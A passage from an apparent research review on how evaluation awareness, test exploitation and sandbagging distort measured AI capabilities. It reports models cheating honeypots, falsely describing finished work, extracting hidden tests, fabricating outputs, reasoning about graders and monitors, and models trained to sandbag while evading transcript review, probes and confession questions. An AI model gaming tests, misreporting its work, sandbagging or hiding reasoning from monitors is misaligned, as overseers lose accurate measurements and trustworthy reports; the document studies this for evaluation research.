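Taking fewer shortcuts can also change a model's capability score. Suppose a shortcut always passes the automatic check, and a model solves half the tasks it attempts without one. If it takes shortcuts at Fable 5.2's rate without the line, it scores 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 67%. At the rate with the line, it scores 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 53.5%. The model's ability is 50% in both cases, so the obvious sign of a test lowers the score and brings it closer to the model's actual ability.

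### False accounts of finished work

peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, also ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots that it is still developing. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts overall and almost never in most of the environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. When peralice skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault. But the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

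A tester who relied on these false reports would have credited the model with solutions it hadn't written. Unlike a model predicting its success before it starts, Fable 5.2 had its code available when it described it. That makes ignorance a less plausible explanation, though a model can lose track of what it wrote. The false reports came from the benchmark runs, not from the comparison with the added line, so they don't show that signs of a test make a model's reports less accurate.

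For comparison, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from TerminalBench 4.0 that wasn't designed as a honeypot but had exploitable flaws. The model exploited them, for instance by moving work outside the function whose speed the test measured. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its low rate of cheating on honeypots is weak evidence of how it behaves on tasks that don't resemble them.

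### Changing the reasoning instead of the prompt

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of open-weight models rather than their prompts. They inserted sentences expressing evaluation awareness partway through the models' chains of thought, or removed such sentences. Jonnalagadda (2026) describes the effect on the models' behaviour as limited, and Donnelly and colleagues describe the effects on the answers as small at most.

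If a model would have solved a problem equally well without writing "this looks like a benchmark", as this result suggests, a tester needn't discard the score because of the remark. But the result doesn't show that recognizing a test has no effect. Removing the sentence leaves the prompt unchanged, so whatever made the model suspect a test can still influence its answer.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed that models can behave differently in test-like settings even when their reasoning has no detected mention of a test. They used models trained to write more type hints when a prompt looked like a test. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that say what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no remaining mention of a test. One model, based on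 Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model still had a gap of 65.3 points. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the experiment can't show how common such hidden differences are in ordinary models, but it does show that removing mentions of a test doesn't reliably remove the effect of recognising one.

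Results also differ between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing evaluation-aware reasoning did change how often models took covert actions. The two findings can both be right, because who is watching may affect a decision about whether to hide something more than it affects an ordinary answer.

### Reaching below the written reasoning

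Feng and colleagues intervened on individual neurons, the single numbers within a layer's activations. They had a judge model find the sentences in which QwQ-32B mentioned being tested, then compared each neuron's activity in those sentences with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They ranked the neurons by

d = (μ_T − μ_O) / s

where μ_T is a neuron's average activation in the sentences about a test, μ_O its average elsewhere, and s the pooled standard deviation. The sign doesn't matter for the ranking, because a neuron that goes quiet during such sentences is also informative. While the model worked on new prompts, the researchers held the top 5,000 neurons at their μ_O values, as if the model were never writing about a test.

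The researchers repeated the procedure on three versions of Olmo 3. The rate of remarks about tests fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. The procedure also lowered the model's internal awareness score, as measured by a probe.

QwQ-32B then refused fewer harmful requests. The model's noticing the test explains only part of this drop. Refusals also fell in responses that had never mentioned a test, and the presence or absence of such remarks accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop.

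Some of the neurons turned out to promote refusal directly. To measure this, Feng and colleagues used a known direction r in the model's activations that is associated with refusing. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, they replaced it with

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

which leaves the output along r as it was and keeps the rest of the change. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. So about half of the drop came from interfering with refusal itself. The same problem could affect the earlier steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in which, according to Donnelly and colleagues, changing test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models.

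Feng and colleagues checked for side effects and found that suppressing these neurons didn't change accuracy on benchmarks of general ability. This result is the more useful one for understanding capability. If recognising a test had made the model try much harder or hold back on those benchmarks, and suppressing the neurons had really removed that recognition, accuracy should have changed.

That is some evidence that ordinary scores don't depend much on whether a model recognizes a test, at least in these models. However, a model may still recognize a test after an intervention suppresses its talk of tests. Models also have little reason to underperform on general benchmarks, whereas they might refuse tasks that test dangerous skills.

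### How refusals lower a capability score

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer. Bharadwaj describes the work as a joint effort of the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. Feng and colleagues also report that studies have linked mentions of tests to more refusals.

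If a model refuses more often when it remarks that a request looks like a test, that doesn't establish that the remark causes the refusal. A crudely harmful request may both look staged and be easy to refuse, so the remark and the refusal would occur together even if neither affected the other. Giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test is a better way to tell.

Jonnalagadda's draft report and the accompanying post, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, describe experiments with 32,170 model responses. In one comparison, when a system prompt stated that safety researchers were about to review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on these prompts, so a tester who looked only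 for such remarks would have missed both effects.

It is unclear why the models moved in opposite directions. One might have treated the researchers' presence as a sign that the request was legitimate, and the other as a sign that someone was checking whether it would refuse. These are guesses, since the review doesn't come up in the reasoning.

A refusal counts as a failure on most capability tests, even if the model could have done the task. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks if it attempted them all, and refuses 40% of them in ordinary use. If it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, its score is (1 − 0.4) × 60% = 36%. The table shows how that score changes if signs of a test change the refusal rate by as much as they did in Jonnalagadda's two models.

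| Condition | Refusals | Score | Range for true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a test | 40% | 36.0% | 36.0–76.0% |
| Refusals rise by 22 points | 62% | 22.8% | 22.8–84.8% |
| Refusals fall by 34 points | 6% | 56.4% | 56.4–62.4% |

The score more than doubles between the second and third rows, although the model's ability doesn't change. The last column shows the range of abilities a tester could infer by counting refusals separately. The range runs from the score itself, if the model would have failed every task it refused, to the score plus the refusal rate, if it would have solved them all.

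Dividing solved tasks by attempted tasks gives the correct 60% in all three rows, but only because of the assumption that refusals don't depend on difficulty. A model might refuse the most realistic attacks and attempt only the simplified exercises. Its success rate on the attempted tasks would then overestimate its success rate on the whole set. Reporting the range is safer, as is rerunning the test with elicitation that reduces refusals.

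The range is also accurate only if the model refuses openly. If it gives a deliberately weak answer instead, the tester records an ordinary failure, and the model's true ability can be above the top of the range.

### What the model thinks the test is for

A model that recognises a test still has to guess what the tester wants. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides remarks about tests into those where the model thinks the user is testing its ability, for example to follow instructions, and those where it thinks the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a dataset for testing models' safeguards, Qwen3-32B complied with requests more often when it wrote the first kind of remark, by 24 to 46 percentage points across all the steering conditions in the study.

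Combining the two kinds of remark would hide this difference. If half of a model's remarks concern ability and half concern boundaries, the overall rate of evaluation awareness might show no relationship with compliance. Again, the request itself could explain some of the difference, because a model is more likely to think of boundaries when a request is plainly dangerous.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a similar pattern in a study published on 3 November 2026. They compared how six models behaved in a test called "respecting warnings" and in comparable real situations taken from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI gives the same overall result in its own post on measuring alignment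 and calls it somewhat surprising.

The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. The purpose they inferred mattered more. Models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, but in 61.3% of those where they correctly concluded that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

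The second guess could lead to failure. Suppose a programming agent finds a note in a project warning it not to overwrite a folder. If the agent thinks the warning is genuine, it should stop. If it thinks a tester planted the note to see whether strangers can give it orders, ignoring the note seems right, and the agent would then fail because it was trying to pass a different test.

Wrong guesses probably aren't the whole explanation. If the models had inferred the right purpose in every attempt and succeeded 61.3% of the time, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points, well short of the largest gap between test and real use. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the guess, since some warnings could have been clearer and so easier both to identify and to respect. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen say that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that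 six models are too few for firm conclusions.

The real cases also contained some signs of a test, since models mentioned being evaluated in up to 23.5% of them. Removing all such signs is difficult. OpenAI also replays anonymised real conversations with new models, using another model to simulate the responses of any tools, but says that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation. Later models may also recognise simulations that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

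### From respecting warnings to capability

Hsu and Arnesen measured conduct, and only some of their findings carry over to capability, including the direction of the error. Their results show that a model that isn't trying to hide anything can still do worse in a test than in real use because it misunderstands what the tester wants. The same could happen in a hacking test if a model thinks the target is a trap and avoids it.

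OpenAI also reports that models with higher test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test gave the wrong level for every model but was of some use for ranking them. A capability test might also be useful for ranking, which would help a developer who wants to know whether a new model is stronger than the last one. It would help much less in judging whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, because that depends on the level. Even the ranking could be wrong for models with similar scores, since the gap between test and real use varies from 10.2 to 37.4 points.

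The size of the gap doesn't carry over to tests of capability. Any model that can read a warning can respect it or ignore it, so it can go from failing to passing just by choosing differently. But a model that can't write a working exploit won't gain that ability by guessing the purpose of the test. Recognizing the test may lead it to try harder, which may matter for tasks at the edge of its ability, or to find a way to pass without doing the task. Recognition can lower scores without a similar limit, because a model can deliberately fail at almost anything it is able to do.

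### Reporting the effect and not only the awareness

Developers have published much more about how often their models recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic adds that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

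A modest average can hide large effects that cancel out. In Jonnalagadda's study, one model's refusal rate fell by 34 points and the other's rose by 22, which averages to a 6-point drop. Tests within a single model could differ in the same way, with some types of prompt producing more refusals and others fewer. The effect on any particular test could then be large even if the average were close to zero.

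*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. For that model, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of behavioural audits using tools for reading a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

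Unlike a count of remarks, this measure tests whether awareness is connected to something the model did. But a model that decides to be more careful and one that decides to refuse both get a high score. The judge also has to infer from a single transcript what the model would have done without that awareness. Running the same task with fewer signs of a test would allow a direct comparison, but only if the new version is less recognisable as a test.

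### What a model says it can do

These experiments all measured models' behavior, such as taking shortcuts, refusing requests and respecting warnings. None of them asked models what they could do, with and without signs of a test, and compared the answers with the models' measured ability. The effect of evaluation awareness on what models say they can do can therefore only be inferred from these results.

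A model's report of its own capabilities could plausibly change when it suspects a test. If a model asked about breaking into power grid controllers thinks someone is testing its boundaries, it may deny the skill as part of declining to help. If it thinks someone is testing its competence, it may claim more than it can do. But the report could also be quite stable, because a model may repeat a habitual answer about itself whatever the context. That answer could be wrong by the same amount every time.

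Barkan and colleagues didn't compare forecasts on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, so their forecasting experiments can't show whether those signs change the forecasts.

A direct experiment could use a few hundred tasks, half of them harmless and half involving dangerous skills, with both halves about equally difficult for the model. The researchers would ask for a chance of success on each task in four separate conversations:

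| Framing of the question | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A user is deciding whether to hand over the job | Ordinary use |
| The same, with an irrelevant line of similar length | The effect of any extra text |
| The question belongs to a benchmark of skill | A test of ability |
| The question belongs to a benchmark of safety | A test of boundaries |

They would measure the model's actual success separately, using the best elicitation available, and compare all four sets of forecasts with that result. If they measured ability again under each framing, signs of a test could lower both the forecast and the score, so a forecast that was too low would look accurate.

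Suppose the model can do 60% of the dangerous tasks. Its average forecast is 70% in ordinary use but 45% under the safety framing, so it goes from overstating its ability by 10 points to understating it by 15. If its forecasts for the harmless tasks stay the same, general modesty is a poor explanation for the drop. The model seems more likely to be adjusting its answers to the subject and the supposed purpose of the test.

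AUROC would then show whether a developer could correct for the shift. A uniform drop of 25 points doesn't change how the forecasts rank. But if the model lowers only the forecasts for tasks it can do, they move closer to the forecasts for tasks it can't do, or below them, and no fixed correction will fix that.

The power-grid developer can carry out only half of this experiment. It can easily and safely ask the model about the skill under several framings, but it has no measurement of the model's actual ability to check the answers against. If the model denies the skill under the safety framing and claims it under the others, at least one answer is wrong. If the model denies the skill every time, the framing probably isn't the cause, but the model could still be mistaken about itself or have learned to deny the skill in every setting.

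## Scores raised by exploiting the test

A model can also score above its real ability by finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. In one case from 2026, this raised a published score by only a quarter of a percentage point, but in another that year, it left the testers without a figure they trusted.

### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that a model has to answer by searching the web. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier, because a better method of detecting cheating had found unintended solutions. The changelog of the model's *System Card* (2026) lists 11 in the highest-scoring set-up, where one copy of the model divides the research among several others. Some answers had leaked onto the web, and the model had found them there instead of working them out.

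Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A model that uses a leaked answer may therefore be able to find the answer without the leak. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been 85.94%, which would probably have understated the model's ability.

Running the questions again may overstate the score slightly. If a model takes a leaked answer only after an honest search has failed, the re-run gives it a second honest attempt, which it doesn't get on the other questions it failed. This affects at most eight questions, so it can't add more than about 0.6 points. For the best set-up with a single copy of the model, Anthropic skipped the re-run and marked three more such solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

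Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only five of its answers to the 11 flagged questions were still correct after the re-run, and its score using several copies of the model fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic's original check had missed some unintended solutions by both models, so the improved check may have missed others.

These counts don't show how often the models recognised the test. Anthropic evidently connects the corrections to evaluation awareness, since it links them to a post with "eval awareness" in its address. But a model can also find a leaked answer without recognising the test, and the changelog doesn't separate those cases from ones where the model had identified the benchmark. Anthropic also reports that it ran BrowseComp with Opus 4.6's extended reasoning switched off, which leaves less text where the model could mention a test.

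### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had a much bigger problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced this measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Testers first time people with relevant expertise on each task to determine its length. They then run the model on the same tasks and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time.

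One curve that describes this is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and k = 1, the model would solve 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is not the time for which the model itself can keep running. It might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

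To estimate h, testers need tasks hard enough for the model to fail a large share of them. If it passes nearly all of them, testers have to extrapolate the curve beyond their longest tasks, and small changes in the results then change the estimate a lot.

### Three estimates from the same runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids to improve its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

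The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed frontier models' time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest value roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the model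 looks either ordinary or far ahead of its time depending only on the scoring rule.

A smaller example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves six honestly, fails one and cheats on three, and the cheating is concentrated in the longer tasks:

| Human time | Solved | Failed | Cheated | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
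|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% | no data | 100% |
| All ten | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 86% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to half at four hours, so the time horizon is four hours. If testers discard the cheating runs, the horizon must be longer, but they can't tell how much longer because no 16-hour runs remain. If cheating counts as success, the success rate never drops to half, so the horizon is beyond the longest tasks. METR had the same problem when it discarded cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several informative long tasks. This is why its interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

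The overall success rates, 60% and 90%, differ much less than the horizons do. Without cheating, the model would have solved anywhere from none to all three of the disputed tasks, so its real result is between six and nine out of ten. The lower limit holds only if the testers caught all the cheating, because any successful exploit they missed would be counted as a solved task.

METR's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty either, because each one describes only how precise the estimate is under a chosen scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure is a cautious choice for anyone who wants to claim that a model is good at programming. It is less cautious for a developer who needs to rule out a dangerous ability, because the model may have been able to do some of the disputed tasks without cheating. A model that gets hold of hidden tests by attacking the program that runs them has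 also shown some ability to hack, even though it failed the programming task.

### Judging the model without the measurement

METR still assessed the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

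That judgement seems reasonable, but neither source can replace the failed measurement. A model can inflate its score on other benchmarks in the same way, so those scores help only if someone has checked the runs behind them. The trend makes a sudden leap unlikely, but the test was supposed to detect such a leap. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

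METR later extended its tests and published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take a person much longer than the old ones. Longer tasks help to locate a horizon beyond the old suite, but they don't settle how to count an exploit. The open-ended tasks may help more with that. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. With a human judge, there is no hidden test suite to extract, although a model could still try to make poor work look good.

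METR believes that the prompts in the test set-up and the exact instructions of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

### Reasoning about the grader

METR also observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's summary gives no figure for how often this occurred in the same run as the cheating, so it does not establish a link between the two. The best evidence on where such reasoning comes from is about an older OpenAI model, o3.

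*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines a stretch of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities before any safety training. Another model read the chains of thought of checkpoints from this stretch to look for metagaming, and the paper compares the share of samples that contained it. Some of the test environments concerned alignment, and the others were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses to measure capability.

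This is the run in which Hobbhahn reported a rise in stated awareness of alignment tests. That increase occurred only on the alignment tests. On the capability tests, the rate stayed at zero throughout, while metagaming rose on both. A tester who looked only for remarks about alignment tests would have found nothing in the engineering tasks, even though the model was reasoning more and more about how they were scored. (The zero is not very surprising, since the engineering tasks weren't alignment tests, and it doesn't cover remarks about being in some other kind of test.)

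In an environment where the model could falsify a log of measurements, metagaming increased steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply a result of the model writing more. The model also came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often to refer to something outside the scenario that might be observing or scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this, and a search for words like "test" or "evaluation" would have missed it.

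A model can metagame without concluding that it is being tested. It may follow an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, and monitors exist in ordinary use as well as in tests. In one environment with an impossible programming task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and detect its workaround, which a programmer at work might also consider. A model can also be wrong about the grader, or use "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

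The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold would block it. Both versions announced the test, but across a range of measures, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform.

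As reasoning about graders increased, the rate of successful reward hacking observed in the training environments remained very low. Further training before OpenAI released o3 hardly changed metagaming on the impossible programming task (62.1% before, 58.3% after), but in the log environment it reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and bad conduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

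They also found metagaming outside tests. After manual review, they confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are tiny and come from different models, but they show that a model can reason about how someone will grade its work when nobody is testing it.

### Exploits without remarks about a test

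The opposite also occurs, with many exploits and hardly any remarks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a data-entry job, one of the files describing the model's tasks was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script that would grade its work, saw that the script checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

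In two other settings, the researchers took programming problems with automatic checks and changed one check to expect a wrong output. A model could then pass every check only by writing a program that gave the wrong output, for example by treating that one input as a special case. In a benchmark with a faulty check of this kind, an honest model would score lower than a dishonest one of equal skill.

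Every frontier model exploited at least five of the eight settings some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models all have successors now, but the researchers' comparison of models before and after training may stay relevant for longer. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. For example, a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%.

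The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings, which include the data-entry job, and 43% in the other five. Much of the training had used mathematics and programming problems, so the models may have carried over habits from it. Greater ability probably accounts for part of the increase, since some of the earlier models never got far enough in the data-entry job to cheat.

The models rarely remarked on being in a test, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the rate "extremely low". They give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote while sorting a user's emails that it might be in an evaluation. They treat the rate as a lower bound, partly because most of the companies show outsiders only a summary of the models' reasoning, or none of it.

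The models didn't need to recognise a test to exploit it. In the data-entry job, the prompt described a loose check that code would apply to the answers. In another setting, a salesperson's assistant was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it by logging a colleague's sale. Real employers use quotas and real users run checking scripts, so a model that believed the work was genuine would have had the same opportunity.

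Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed less in the two settings with an altered check. This supports METR's view that instructions influence cheating. Such instructions aren't a complete remedy, because testers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of.

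A high score obtained through a loophole therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the test, nor does a remark about the test show that the score is too high. Recognition can even make exploits rarer, as when Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts after its prompt included a line identifying the task as a benchmark. A tester can measure how much an exploit raised a score by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again, as Anthropic did with its 11 questions. To find out whether recognition affected the exploit, the tester has to leave the loophole open and vary how much the task looks like a test.

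## An exercise in finding models that hide what they can do

Testers can correct an inflated score once they find the exploit behind it. A score lowered by sandbagging is harder to correct, because testers first have to suspect it, and normally nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published an exercise in which the testers' conclusions could be checked. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team try to identify those models.

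### The rules

The team that prepared the models (the red team) trained the sandbagging ones to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a particular cue. With the cue they worked normally, which showed they still had the ability. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the cue on at least one test. An honest model had to score no more than 5 points below the model it came from, so that nobody could argue it was sandbagging too. The red team could also give any model odd habits that didn't affect its scores, to attract false accusations.

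The team looking for sandbaggers (the blue team) received the models and their results on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. It had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four models under investigation, since a real audit might involve only one model.

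The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them. It didn't learn its results from the first phase before starting the second.

### The results

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
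| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a disguised copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 95% |

The red team won. Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. With training, it got Cedar and Maple right but Oak wrong, so it classified two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if it had called them all honest.

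Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The blue team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where it put the probability of sandbagging at 92%, but Oak wasn't sandbagging on that test under the game's rules. It gave a probability of 75% for the hacking tasks, where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also think the blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the 90% rule.

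Five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get no more than one right 19% of the time. The exercise is more informative about why each method worked or didn't.

### Reading transcripts and changing the prompt

The blue team read transcripts, by hand and with AI agents, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the cue, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, which a model that couldn't count might also have given. The weaker model Cedar had learned to imitate answered 6.

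Honest models also aroused suspicion. One AI agent was suspicious of Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions, because the model might have aimed close to 50% to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the blue team's comparison model, padded to look bigger. The blue team expected a bigger model to do better, found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, and became 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging.

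Transcripts had been more useful in an easier practice game, where one sandbagging model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. That model had been trained on examples written under an instruction to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they can't rule it out.

The blue team also reran the tests with worked examples and with sixteen system prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. But honest models improved too, each with different prompts, and Yew tended to gain more than Cedar. The blue team couldn't repeat every combination of prompt, model and test often enough to rule out chance.

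Trying to get the models to confess didn't help either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports how Cedar, Oak and the original Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team had made both, answered 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar got six of them wrong. When asked whether its training had taught it to sandbag only on hacking exercises with tools, Oak correctly answered yes, but Cedar and the original Llama also answered yes, falsely. Oak's answer is therefore no evidence of sandbagging, since the model gave the same answer before the red team changed it.

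### Reading the models' activations

The blue team trained linear probes to distinguish a model's activations when playing an honest character from its activations when playing a dishonest one, then applied the probes to the tests. Cedar's readings were higher than the comparison model's on many of them. This was probably the best evidence against Cedar the team had in the first 160 hours, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it.

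The blue team had good reasons for caution. The probes also reacted to double negatives, a habit the red team had given Baobab and Oak to try to cause false alarms. Maple's readings looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. Oak's readings were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the cue.

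It is also hard to decide how high a reading has to be to count as deception. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study whose method the blue team had followed. The earlier study reported catching 96% of deceptive answers on one dataset, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected how the cut-off was set.

After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because noise can disrupt sandbagging more than it disrupts the underlying skill. They divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. At those ratios, a score of 50% would rise to about 55% for a model that was sandbagging and 52% for one that wasn't, which is too small a difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

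### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took a single transcript in which Claude Opus 4 solved a problem from one of the tests, fine-tuned a model on it many times, and kept the version that scored best on that test. Cedar's scores rose above those it achieved with its cue, and they tended to rise most on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. This took the blue team from 25% to 96%.

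One demonstration was probably enough because the training only had to undo the model's habit of underperforming. A single solved problem contains far too little information to teach a model science or programming.

The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems, saw no improvement in its hacking, and lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was hiding its ability to 49%. It ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks. The researchers later found that one correct hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the blue team.

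But the cue raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points. Anyone who took the whole 35-point gain as hidden ability would have estimated that the red team had hidden nearly three times as much as it had.

Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always gave the same replies, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the demonstration. Keeping the best of many versions also inflates the gain somewhat, because the best score is partly due to luck.

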